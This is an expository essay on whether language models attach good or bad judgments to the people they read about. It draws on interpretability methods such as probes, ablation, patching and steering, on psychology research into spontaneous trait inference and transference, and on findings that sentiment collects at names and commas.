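# Do language models bind evaluative judgments to the people and groups they mention?

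## What it would mean for a model to attach a judgment to a person

An evaluative judgment, or evaluation, is a statement or representation of how good or bad someone is. "Sam is cruel" is an evaluation, while "Sam is tall" is only a description. People who hear about a bad deed tend to attribute the matching trait to whoever did it (spontaneous trait inference), and sometimes to the person who told them about it (spontaneous trait transference). Large language models, which write by predicting text one small piece at a time, also process many accounts of what people did. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, have tools for testing whether models do something similar.

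Suppose a model reads "Dana said that Sam kicked the dog." Later in the text, Sam and Dana apply for a job, and someone asks the model to compare them. The model could attach a bad evaluation to Sam, who did the kicking, or to Dana, who only reported it. A reader might fairly think less of Dana for telling tales, or more of Dana for speaking up, but it would be odd to judge Dana as cruel. The model could also attach the evaluation to Lee, a third applicant mentioned next, or to plumbers in general if the text says Sam is a plumber. Or it could store no judgment and use the original sentence to work out what it implies about Sam only when the question arrives. Sam would probably lose the job in that case too, so the hiring decision alone cannot show whether the model had stored a judgment beforehand.

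### How a transformer reads the sentence

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains in plain terms. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it. The list at one token in one layer is an activation. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If each word and the full stop in the sentence about the dog are one token each, Gaperon would compute 256 activations for that sentence, or a little over a million numbers.

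In each layer, attention gives each token information from earlier tokens, never later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the final activation at the last token, so any information that affects the prediction must reach that activation.

This one-way rule limits where the model can store a judgment about Sam. When the model processes "Sam" in "Dana said that Sam kicked the dog", it has not yet reached "kicked". The activation at "Sam" therefore cannot contain an evaluation of the kick, and the model does not go back to revise it. The evaluation can first appear at "kicked", the words after it or the full stop. The model keeps a cache of numbers for every token it has processed, and later tokens attend to that cache, so the next mention of the name, in "Sam applied for the job", can retrieve material from the first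 sentence. A judgment stored on Sam's name therefore has to be stored on a later mention of the name. The same is true for Dana.

### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. The researcher collects activations from many sentences about cruel and kind people, labels them, and checks whether the classifier can sort new ones. The probe receives only the activations, not the text, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Often the probe is equivalent to a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which one property varies. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) use honesty to illustrate an even simpler way to find a direction. The researcher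 runs the model on instructions to be honest and on instructions to lie, then takes the difference between the two sets of activations.

A well-known weakness of probes is that they can detect information the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it. To learn what information a model uses, researchers have to interfere with the model.

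Ablation removes a direction from an activation. Write h for the activation and u for the direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·u, which comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, measures how far h extends along u. The new activation is

h' = h − (h·u)u

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (1, −7), and u = (0.6, 0.8) points from bad to good. Then h·u = 0.6 − 5.6 = −5, which is a strongly bad reading. Subtracting −5u from h adds (3, 4), giving h' = (4, −3). Now h'·u = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the evaluation has been removed, while the part of h at right angles to u is unchanged.

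Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, used this formula to remove a good/bad direction at every layer and token of three models. The direction was built from short texts in nine emotion categories. The models then classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in one model, 15.8 in another and 37.2 in the third, which was left at chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

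Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, got a much weaker result. In two small Qwen models, probes given only eight emotion scores could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89 and 91 percent accuracy. Yet removing the emotion directions lowered performance by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than a random removal of matched size. Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from procedure. Khan and colleagues intervened at a single layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which uses the same formula on a different behaviour, explains that later layers can restore the removed component unless the intervention covers every layer. Khan and colleagues also scaled each removal to disturb the activations about as much as the random one did, which is a stricter comparison. Even so, a probe can reach 90 percent accuracy in a model where removing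 the probed directions does little harm, so a study that reports only the probe has not shown that the model relies on what the probe found.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the copied activation carried information that the model used. For Sam, the researcher could use two texts that differ in one word, "Sam kicked the dog" and "Sam walked the dog", and copy only the activation at the later mention of "Sam".

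Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to test whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the behaviour needs it. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used steering to attach a good or bad state to something with no meaning of its own. A model wrote passages about visits to two "zones" with labels such as K7 and M2. The researchers then had the model process the same text again, adding a good/bad direction only during the turns about one zone. They turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. In five of seven models, the choice moved towards the zone with the good state and away from the zone with the bad one, more so at higher doses, although the visible text was the same.

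As controls, Berg and Kaiser also built directions for descriptive contrasts (large/small, indoor/outdoor and fast/slow), and found them nearly at right angles to the good/bad direction. In those five models, adding the descriptive directions moved the choice less than adding the good/bad direction at equal strength. So a probe or a steering effect for "tall" should not count as evidence about "cruel", even if the model links both words to the right person.

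### The page and the training data

Sam's poor rating may have nothing to do with the dog. A model trained on an enormous amount of text may learn to judge plumbers, or people with a certain name, negatively. That is a learned attitude, meaning a judgment of an entity (a person, group or character that a text refers to) that the model brings from training. An in-context evaluation is a judgment that the model forms from the text it is given. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model starts each new conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Unless someone supplies notes from earlier conversations, any negative judgment specific to this Sam has to come from the current text.

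Training still supplies the background knowledge that kicking dogs is bad, while the text supplies the fact that Sam did it. To separate an in-context evaluation from a learned attitude, a researcher can swap the names and write "Sam said that Dana kicked the dog." The in-context evaluation should move to Dana, while any learned attitude toward the name Sam should stay with that name. Name audits test for learned attitudes by changing only the name in otherwise identical cases and comparing the decisions. Learned attitudes and in-context evaluations can also interact, since a model might treat the same kick as worse under one name than under another. Detecting this requires testing both names, each with and without the kick.

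### Five tests

The strong claim is that a model stores an aggregated evaluation of an entity on that entity's tokens. This requires the evaluation to be readable from those tokens, apply to that entity and not to others mentioned nearby, combine several statements, persist into later text, and affect the model's outputs or decisions.

Philosophers ask for something like readability and use before they call an internal state a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient: the state carries information about some feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Jacqueline Harding also requires that a representation could be wrong. Yetman leaves this out, arguing that a map with most of its streets wrong is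 still useful to a driver who stays on the highways. The five tests don't depend on accuracy either, so the model could store a bad evaluation of Sam even if Dana made the whole thing up.

Readability is the easiest test to pass. A researcher trains a probe on other people and other deeds, so that it can't succeed just by detecting dogs, and applies it to "Sam" in "Sam applied for the job." The model passes if the probe classifies Sam as bad when Sam has kicked the dog and neutral when Sam has walked it. If the two readings match, the model fails, at least for that layer and that kind of probe.

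Belonging is harder to show, because a negative passage may make every name in it read as negative. To pass, the later "Sam" must read as bad while "Dana" and "Lee" do not, and the readings must swap when the names do. If all three read as equally bad, the probe has picked up the tone of the passage. Models do have mechanisms for matching properties to entities. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models, describes one that uses position in the text and others that take over where position becomes unreliable. But a reading on one person's tokens may be about someone else. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) could recover one character's trait from the next character's tokens, along a separate direction that represented the previous character. A probe on Lee's tokens might therefore detect that the previous person was cruel, which is not a judgment about Lee.

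In Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment, the good or bad state attached to the correct zone but mostly not to whoever was there. The model's own choice shifted about as much when the steered passages described someone else's visit as when they described its own. Its predictions for a third person, who had never been to either zone, shifted at least as much as its own choice did.

Testing for combination requires a text with more than one deed. For example, a text might say that Sam kicked the dog, drove a neighbour to hospital and never repaid a loan. If the later "Sam" holds a running total, the judgment read from it should drop, recover a little and drop again as each statement is added, rather than simply match the last one. Alternatively, the model might leave each fact at its place in the text and combine them only when needed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang,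 Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this second pattern with objects in boxes. The models read what seven boxes contained, then a series of changes, then a question about one box. At the end of the question, probes could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 percent accuracy, against 50 percent by chance. Probes for where each object was among all the boxes stayed below 30 percent, against about 12 percent by chance. The researchers also could not read a box's updated contents from the phrases that changed them. The models seem to have gathered what they needed once they had the question.

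Tracking the contents of a box differs from judging a person, because good and bad deeds might combine into a single number, while a list of contents does not. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) found that sentiment does collect on commas, full stops and names before any question is asked. Still, a serious alternative is that the model gathers the relevant information only when a question calls for it, and a study must rule this out to show that the model stores a total.

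A lasting judgment should persist across intervening text. One test is to put a page about office parking between the sentence about the dog and the application. If "Sam" still reads as bad after that page, that is encouraging, though the model may simply have attended to "kicked" again. A stricter test mentions Sam once in the middle of the parking page and blocks the later text from attending to the first sentence. The model passes only if the evaluation still reaches the later text through the middle mention. Berg and Kaiser's result makes a pass plausible, since their good or bad state outlasted the steering and reached the choice through the cache. But they induced that state themselves, so their result doesn't show whether an ordinary sentence about a dog leaves the same kind of trace.

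A probe cannot show whether the model uses the evaluation it finds on a person's name. To test that, we can ask the model to score Sam for the job, then patch the later "Sam" with the activation from the run in which Sam only walked the dog. If the score rises, and patching in an activation from an unrelated run does not have the same effect, the model was using what that token held. If the score stays the same, the model was getting its answer elsewhere, most likely from "kicked". Bogdan and Lindsey got this kind of negative result with neutral traits. Changing the copy of a trait on the next character's tokens had practically no effect when they asked whether anyone in the list had that trait, though the same tokens did matter when they asked who came after whom. The test therefore needs more than one question, because a model might not use the evaluation on Sam's name when it ranks plumbers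 but might use it when someone needs a dog-sitter.

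## How people attach traits to those they hear about and to those who speak

Psychologists faced the storage problem long before today's language models. Someone asked what Sam is like will answer, but the question may have prompted the judgment. So researchers who study spontaneous trait inference instead have people read about behaviour, usually in what looks like a memory study, and then give them a memory task that would be easier or harder if they had already made a judgment.

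### Judgments nobody asked for

Winter and Uleman opened the field in 1984 with a cued-recall experiment. In such experiments, people read sentences, such as one about somebody carrying an old woman's groceries across the street, and later try to recall them with the help of cue words. Some of the cues are traits that the behaviour implies, such as "helpful". Bassili and Smith (1986), in *On the Spontaneity of Trait Attribution*, trace the reasoning to the encoding specificity principle, which holds that a cue works best if it was in the person's mind when the memory formed. The word "helpful" is not in the sentence, so if it prompts a reader to recall the sentence, the reader presumably thought of the trait while reading.

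Cued recall has two weaknesses. Someone given the word "helpful" could think of typical helpful acts and so remember the groceries, without having inferred the trait while reading. Even someone who did infer it might have linked it only to the act, since carrying groceries is helpful whoever does it. *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott, Brockmann and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of the whole literature, classes cued recall among the methods that do not test a link between trait and actor. It excludes cued recall from its main analysis, citing earlier criticism of the method and effect sizes that are not comparable with those of other methods.

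Carlston and Skowronski addressed the second problem in 1994 with a method called savings in relearning. Participants first see photographs of people, each with a description of something the person did. Later they learn pairs, each made up of one of those photographs and a trait word. The earlier description implied the trait in some pairs but not in others. Finally, participants see the photographs alone and try to recall the trait words.

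Suppose the first phase described a man kicking a dog, and a participant now has to learn to pair his face with "cruel". A participant who already linked his face to cruelty is relearning the pair. If study time is equal, better recall of the implied pairs suggests that participants had already partly learned them, which could only have happened in the first phase. They don't have to remember the dog or know that they made a judgment.

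Bott and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.62 across 54 savings comparisons. They measured the effect as d_z, which is the average difference between two conditions within the same people, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, this means about 73 percent of participants recall the implied pairs better than the others.

Todorov and Uleman instead used a task in which an inference would cause mistakes. Participants memorised faces paired with sentences, then saw a face with a trait word and said whether the word had been in that person's sentence. On the critical trials it had not, but someone who inferred "cruel" while reading might misremember having read it. *Spontaneous trait inferences are bound to actors' faces* (2002) reports six such experiments, with up to 120 behaviours shown for five seconds each. Participants falsely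 recognised implied traits more often than unrelated traits shown with the same face, so they weren't simply saying yes to that face. They also falsely recognised a trait more often with the face of the person whose behaviour implied it than with other familiar faces, so the word alone didn't explain the errors. Their follow-up paper, *The efficiency of binding spontaneous trait inferences to actors' faces* (2003), found the same effect with two-second exposures and with shallow processing of the material.

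In these studies, the actor's face was the only one on the screen, so the results don't quite show that people attach the trait to the actor in particular. Todorov and Uleman (2004), in *The person reference process in spontaneous trait inferences*, therefore showed participants two faces at once, with a sentence about one of them. Participants later falsely recognised the implied trait more often with the actor's face than with the control face. The result held with a set of 120 faces, after a week's delay, when both faces got equal attention, and when the face at test had a different orientation. This is the nearest human counterpart to finding that a language model binds a negative judgment to "Sam" but not to "Lee", who is mentioned in the same passage.

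Bott and colleagues found an average effect of 0.59 across all methods except cued recall, based on 86 publications and 13,630 participants. Tests given after a separate learning phase produced larger effects (0.69) than tests given straight after each behaviour (0.38). The delayed effects should have been smaller if reading about the kick only brought the word "cruel" to mind for a moment. But part of the difference may arise during the test itself, if an impression biases what people retrieve. Culture mattered less than the researchers had expected. The effect was 0.62 in Western samples and 0.51 in Chinese and Japanese samples, a difference that was not statistically significant.

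In the meta-analysis, the average effect fell to 0.22 when the control word was the opposite of the implied trait, and the confidence interval included zero. That average comes from only ten effect sizes. Still, "kind" and "cruel" are opposite evaluations, and if people mix them up this easily, some of these tests may be detecting the topic of a behaviour (how someone treats animals) more than people's evaluation of it.

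### Traits that attach to the speaker

In 1998, Skowronski, Carlston, Mae and Crawford studied how people see someone who, like Dana, only describes what another person did. In their first study, communicators became associated with the traits they described in others, and the association lasted over time. In the second, the association affected participants' impressions, and they judged the communicator to have more of the specific trait described. In the third, the association formed even though participants had no logical basis for inferring anything about the communicator. The fourth study found a similar result with more naturalistic material. The researchers called the phenomenon spontaneous trait transference and attributed it to mindless association.

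Listeners associate a speaker with the traits that speaker describes in others, even when they already know something about the speaker. Mae, Carlston and Skowronski (1999), in *Spontaneous Trait Transference to Familiar Communicators*, found this in three studies, including when the trait contradicted what participants knew. Brown and Bassili (2002) replaced the photographs of people with pictures of objects, including a banana, and found that the traits became associated with the objects too.

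Transference is weaker than inference about the actor, and it depends on how the face is displayed. In *Two faces are better than one*, Goren and Todorov told participants clearly that the person in the photograph had nothing to do with the behaviour, and transference still occurred. It disappeared when they separated the face from the behaviour perceptually, though inferences about actors remained intact. They also found no transference in three experiments that showed a relevant face together with an irrelevant one.

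A language model has only people's names, not their photographs, so a small experiment that also used names alone is particularly relevant. *Spontaneous trait inference and transference* (Ramos, Garcia-Marques and Hamilton, 2018) reports a false-recognition experiment in which 52 students read twelve sentences for five seconds each. In half of the sentences, the named person acted ("Christopher Allen visited a sick friend in the hospital"), and in the other half, the named person reported what a friend had done. After four minutes of anagrams, the students saw each name with a trait word and said whether the word had been in that person's sentence.

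Participants falsely recognised 52 percent of traits that matched an actor's behaviour and 35 percent of traits taken from someone else's. For speakers, the figures were 37 and 45 percent. This difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the one expected from transference. It made no difference whether participants were told to form an impression or to memorise the sentences.

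I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because each student contributed only two matching and two mismatching trials per role, and the actor effect, at 0.30, barely passes the usual threshold for significance. The contrast between actors and speakers has stronger statistical support, but part of it comes from that unexplained reversal among the speakers. Ramos and colleagues want a larger replication, and they had no condition with faces to compare directly. If the result holds up, people attach a trait to someone they know only by name when that person performed the action, but they need to see the speaker before they attach it to the speaker as well.

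### Thinking or linking

Carlston and Skowronski argued in 2005 that two different processes are involved. In their view, people who read about Sam draw a conclusion about what Sam is like. They draw no conclusion about Dana, and link the trait to Dana only because they had both in mind at the same time. Ramos and colleagues list the main evidence: inferences about actors are generally stronger than transference, they spread more readily to other traits, and certain instructions weaken them without affecting transference.

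The last of these points comes from *Interfering with inferential, but not associative, processes underlying spontaneous trait inference* (Crawford, Skowronski and colleagues, 2007). In these studies, some people described their own behaviour and others described someone else's. The researchers asked participants to consider whether each statement was true or a lie, which gave them something other than character to think about. This instruction reduced the savings effect and lowered trait ratings for people describing themselves, but changed neither for people describing others.

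That pattern is evidence against a simple objection to transference, that participants forget who did what and think Dana kicked the dog. If they did, the instruction should have weakened both effects. Distraction is another possible explanation, but the third study's results did not fit it. In *Inference making and linking both require thinking*, Wells, Skowronski and colleagues later reported four studies in which reducing participants' available mental capacity weakened both inference and transference. This finding makes transference harder to describe as effortless and fits poorly with Todorov and Uleman's results at two seconds. It also gives some support to Crawford and colleagues, since an instruction that merely used up capacity should have weakened both effects.

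*A Connectionist Model of Spontaneous Trait Inference and Spontaneous Trait Transference* (Orghian, Garcia-Marques and colleagues, 2015) showed that the evidence doesn't require separate processes for trait inference and trait transference. The connectionist model is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. It learned only by association, and it reproduced the four main findings researchers had used to separate inference from transference.

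This example shows how that could work, using a rule that Ramos and colleagues suggest as a possibility and numbers I made up. The strength of a link is the person's visual salience plus their relevance to the deed, and a link lasts only if its strength is at least 0.4. A face has a salience of 0.5 and a name has 0.1. The actor has a relevance of 0.5 and the speaker has 0.

| Person | Salience | Relevance | Strength | Does the link last? |
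|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, shown by face | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Speaker, shown by face | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Actor, given by name | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Speaker, given by name | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | No |

This gives stronger links for actors than for speakers, and transference to faces but not to names. If thinking about lies halves the relevance of the deed, the link to the actor's face drops from 1.0 to 0.75. The link to the speaker's face stays at 0.5 because the deed was never relevant to the speaker. A single process therefore produces the pattern Crawford and colleagues found.

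Orghian, Ramos and Garcia-Marques (2018) give this view some support in *You are Cruel Even If He Did It*. They found that behaviour activates the trait similarly in both cases, but that the cases differ in how strongly the trait becomes linked to the person. I have a reservation about the relevance term. Giving Sam a relevance of 0.5 and Dana 0 requires first working out who kicked the dog, which already takes a fair amount of comprehension. The remaining dispute is whether people then infer "Sam is like this" from "Sam did this".

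A listener might also wonder why Dana chose to tell the story and draw a conclusion about Dana from that. Transference would then itself be an attribution. *Re-examining Spontaneous Trait Transference from an Attributional Perspective* (published online 28 September 2025) examines this possibility by testing what moderates the effect.

An account based on the speaker's choice of topic has trouble explaining why traits attach to a banana, which doesn't choose what to talk about. If listeners reason about that choice, the effect should also persist when they know the speaker only by name and see no photograph, because the speaker still chooses what to say. The experiment by Ramos and colleagues found no sign that it did. Attribution may well contribute in ordinary conversation, where people do have views about gossips, but it can't fully explain the effect.

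### Good and bad without the trait

The word "cruel" both describes a trait and expresses a negative judgment, and the experiments so far don't separate the two. Bott and colleagues excluded studies that measured evaluations of a person, so their average of 0.59 covers only traits.

Schneid, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking About Other People*, first tested whether reading about a person's behaviour makes it easier to learn other traits of the same value. If readers simply come to see the man who kicked the dog as "bad", they should also find it easier to learn "dishonest" with his face. The researchers found no evidence of this. In a second experiment, participants relearned words for good and bad instead of traits, and this time the earlier reading did make learning easier. A third experiment, using the false-recognition method, found both trait inferences and evaluations. The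 same sentence can therefore lead readers both to infer a trait and to form an evaluation, and the researchers raise the possibility that the two are independent.

A probe for "cruel" and a probe for "bad" could therefore give different results for the same name, and failing to detect one trait would not rule out the other.

*Spontaneous Evaluative Inferences and Their Relationship to Spontaneous Trait Inferences* (Schneid, Carlston and Skowronski, 2015) confirmed with modified savings tasks that people form such evaluations spontaneously. Schneid's dissertation, *Feelings and intuitions*, supports the view that spontaneous evaluations are unconscious, involuntary and relatively efficient. It also covers the transference of evaluations.

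There is also evidence that people attach evaluations to names. In a 2015 experiment by Wang, Bastiaansen and Yang, as described by Ramos and colleagues, people read a name in a sentence about good or bad behaviour, then saw the name alone while the researchers recorded their brain's electrical activity. Names from the positive sentences produced a larger late positive potential, a component of the signal that Ramos and colleagues associate with positivity. This is fairly close to reading a language model's activation at a later mention of "Sam". But the participants were rating the names as good or bad during the recording, so we cannot tell whether they had already evaluated the names before they had to give a rating.

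### New evidence and old stereotypes

Olcaysoy Okten and Moskowitz (2020), in *Easy to Make, Hard to Revise*, predicted that people store several inferences about a person independently, rather than keeping a running total in which a kind act partly cancels a cruel one. In two experiments, new information that contradicted the first trait left the original inference unaffected. In two more, the inferences persisted over 48 hours. This suggests that a reader could consider Sam both "cruel" and "helpful" without combining the two into an overall judgment. However, these experiments tested traits, and a separate good/bad evaluation might combine information more readily.

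Moskowitz found in 1993 that people organise the traits they infer around the person who acted, even when told only to memorise sentences.

When people have to judge someone, they might consult a stored trait, or they might retrieve particular behaviours and infer the trait on the spot. The second possibility is also the main alternative to storage in a language model. In Sherman's studies, people who knew little about someone retrieved behaviours. As they learned more, they came to rely on a stored summary, and they did so sooner when the behaviour was extreme. The same shift occurred with unfamiliar groups. Sherman points out that retrieving a behaviour doesn't prove that no trait was stored, since people may lack confidence in a trait and check it against what they remember. The participants also knew they were forming impressions, so the findings may not carry over to impressions formed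 spontaneously.

Group membership affects how quickly people form a summary judgment of a group. Sherman and colleagues assigned people to arbitrary groups and told them about good or bad behaviours by their own group or the other one. Participants soon held good opinions of their own group and bad opinions of the other without relying on remembered behaviours. They still had to recall the behaviours to form bad opinions of their own group or good opinions of the other.

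People may judge a familiar group by its stereotype, a learned attitude, without retrieving any memory of what its members have done. Participants who judged a group of engineers on stereotypical traits never retrieved the engineers' behaviours, even when they had learned little about the group. They did retrieve behaviours when judging traits outside the stereotype.

Stereotypes also change what people infer from a given act. Wigboldus, Sherman and colleagues had participants read about behaviours that did or didn't fit a stereotype, then decide whether a trait word had been in the text. A slow "no" suggests that the reader had already inferred the trait. Participants doing a second task at the same time were slower to reject traits when the behaviour fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. In Sherman's other experiments, people rehearsing an eight-digit number paid closer attention to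 behaviour that didn't fit the stereotype and remembered its details better, but were less able to infer a trait from it. This suggests that the participants in the first study hadn't simply ignored such behaviour.

People seem to form stronger impressions of someone's traits when they can place that person in a group. In a 2019 study of 112 participants, Norman and Chen reported that people made weaker trait inferences about racially ambiguous faces than about faces they could easily categorise. People also apply a group's traits to its members. In *Tell Me Where You Live*, a study of neighbourhoods and their residents, participants did this more when the group seemed tightly knit, and this difference accounted for about 21 percent of the variance in their scores not explained by other factors.

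Zhang and Wang (2018), in *The Primacy-of-Warmth Effect on Spontaneous Trait Inferences*, found that Chinese undergraduates inferred traits more readily from behaviour that implied warmth or its absence than from behaviour that implied competence, the other main dimension in research on stereotypes. This held both for bringing a trait to mind and for attaching it to the person. Kicking a dog implies a lack of warmth, so it is a favourable test case, and a model that attached cruelty to Sam might still not do the same with clumsiness.

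### How to tell inference from association

Suppose a person or a model has read "Dana said that Sam kicked the dog", and afterwards both names have negative associations, with Sam's the stronger. If the stronger association moves to Dana when a researcher swaps the names, mere presence in the sentence can't explain it. But word order might, because the kicker's name is also next to "kicked". "The dog was kicked by Sam, Dana said" changes both names' positions and puts them closer together, so if the association depends on who kicked the dog, it should still be stronger for Sam. The distance between Dana's name and the kick is also worth varying on its own, as a textual version of Goren and Todorov's separated faces. A conclusion about Dana's character should be the same whether the name is two words from the kick or twenty, while an association that comes from proximity should weaken with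 distance.

A harder test is to give a reason to discount the story. If the next sentence reveals that Dana made it all up, an inference about Sam should fade, and Dana should now look dishonest. A bare association should not fade, because "Sam" and "kicked" are still together in the text. The human experiments only partly tested this. Crawford and colleagues had people consider whether a statement was a lie, which is different from telling them that it was. If the judgment of Sam did not fade, the result would be ambiguous, because people are poor at revising even the inferences they did draw.

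Spread to other traits is less reliable than it seems for distinguishing an inference about a person from an association. Inferences about actors are supposed to generalise more than transference does, but Schneid, Crawford and colleagues found no savings in relearning for other traits of the same valence, even with actors. If "Sam" reads as cruel but not as dishonest, the reading could therefore still be an inference about Sam.

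I think the most informative thing to measure is which trait the speaker acquires. Association would copy Sam's trait to Dana, so Dana would also be judged cruel. Someone who reasoned about Dana would more likely conclude that Dana is a gossip, or brave if Sam is Dana's boss. It would also help to include an object in the sentence, as with the banana. If Sam was holding a leash, and "leash" is later judged as cruel as "Dana", then Dana's role as the speaker probably didn't cause the effect.

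## Sentiment gathered at names and commas

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023; revised and published in 2024) provides the earliest evidence that language models store evaluations on neutral words. It found that sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) collects on commas, full stops and names. This finding comes close to the strong claim about Sam, but the paper measured sentiment mostly at punctuation and far less often at names.

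### One direction for good and bad

The researchers began with film reviews built from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." They recorded activations at thirty positive and thirty negative adjectives and looked for the direction that best separates the two groups. Their simplest method subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Another, k-means, sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

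In GPT-2 small, the methods gave similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles. The methods agreed less in some other models, and in StableLM-3B two of them had a similarity of only 0.30. The sentiment direction therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

The sentiment direction responds to context as well as to single words. In "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" is negative in GPT-2 small's first layers and positive in later ones. The reading along the k-means direction changed sign in 96 percent of 27 such negations. A judgment of Sam would also have to depend on context, because "Sam never kicked the dog" contains most of the words of the accusation it denies.

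To find out whether models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the part of an activation that lies along it. If h is the activation from a negative review, g its counterpart from a positive review and u the direction, the new activation is

h' = h + (g·u − h·u)u

If h·u is −5 and g·u is 4, the swap adds 9u to h and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In Pythia-1.4b, a swap in one layer along the direction found by alignment search reversed the prediction for every template review and for 53.5 percent of phrases from real reviews. The k-means direction reversed 73 and 15 percent, respectively, and a random direction almost none. Alignment search selects the direction by its effect on the output, and the researchers warn that it can overfit, so the lower k-means figures are a useful check on its results.

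### The second "movie"

The template ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model has to supply a word like "great" or "terrible". GPT-2 small does this partly by attending from the last token directly back to "incredible" and "enjoyed", and partly by an indirect route through tokens in between.

Each layer's attention is split into heads, each of which draws on its own selection of earlier tokens. The researchers traced the task to nine heads. Two heads in layer 7 carry sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", and heads in layers 8 and 9 carry it from there to the last token. Interfering with the layer-7 heads along this route shifted the model's preference for the right word by 7 percent for one head and 4 percent for the other.

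The model attaches the verdict to a later mention of the film, as it would have to do with a stored judgment of Sam. But the effects are small, and the template leaves a lot untested. It includes only one film, so it can't test whether the model would attach the verdict to the right one among several. The adjective and the verb always agree, so it also can't test how the model weighs praise against blame.

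### What was measured at names

In a second toy task, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves parties and joins them, and both are invited to a gala. The text ends with "Jack feels very", and the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred "excited" to "nervous". They compared this with a run in which they swapped the characters' preferences. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do the task.

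They first picked out the five heads with the most effect on the answer. From the last token, these heads drew mainly on the second "Jack" or on "feels". From those two tokens, most of the important heads drew on the comma after "Jack loves parties". One head in layer 12 stood out for carrying information from that comma to both tokens. The researchers then used path patching, which copies activations from another run only along a chosen route, and confirmed for several heads that this information affected the answer. So sentiment seems to travel from the phrase to its comma, then to the second "Jack" and "feels", and finally to the answer.

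The evidence that sentiment gathers at names consists of these attention patterns and path-patching results. The researchers did not remove the sentiment direction at the second "Jack" alone to measure how much worse the answer became. They mostly analyzed the name and "feels" together, so how much the name contributes on its own is unknown.

The task does offer some evidence that the model ties sentiment to a particular person. Carl and Jack always have opposite preferences, so the model can't answer from the story's overall tone and has to use information from the right comma. The timing is also suggestive, because the model starts gathering sentiment at the second "Jack", before it reaches "feels very". However, a gala invitation makes a question about mood easy to predict.

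A bigger difficulty is that "Jack loves parties" describes Jack's attitude to parties, not whether Jack is a good person, since cruel people can love parties too. The information at Jack's name is therefore closer to a character's emotion than to a judgment of Jack. Other researchers have since studied characters' emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What was measured at commas

The evidence at punctuation is much stronger. In the party stories, the researchers held each head's attention pattern fixed and swapped only the content it drew from the phrases about parties, from the commas and full stops, or from both. The table shows the resulting percentage fall in the model's preference for the right mood word. A fall of more than 100% means the preference reversed.

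| Model | Phrases and punctuation | Phrases only | Punctuation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 75 | 38 | 37 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 152 | 46 | 68 |
| Mistral-7b | 155 | 16 | 100 |
| Gemma-2b | 152 | 68 | 42 |
| Gemma-7b | 120 | 42 | 52 |
| Qwen-1.8b | 181 | 71 | 72 |
| Qwen-7b | 145 | 32 | 36 |

In Pythia-2.8b, half the effect passes through punctuation. In Qwen-7b, however, swapping either source alone does only about a quarter as much damage as swapping both, which suggests that one can partly stand in for the other.

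Punctuation also matters more as the text gets longer. When the question came soon after the phrases, swapping the full stops in Pythia-2.8b had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, such as a remark about someone's hat, the ratio rose to 1.15.

To test natural text, Tigges and colleagues used one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent, while guessing would give 50. They then replaced each activation's value along the sentiment direction with the average value. This cut accuracy to 62 percent when done at every token and layer, and to 82 percent when done only at commas. Doing the same along random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

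Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, and changing only the sentiment direction there lowered it by 18. Nearly all the information at the commas that helped with this task was therefore along the sentiment direction.

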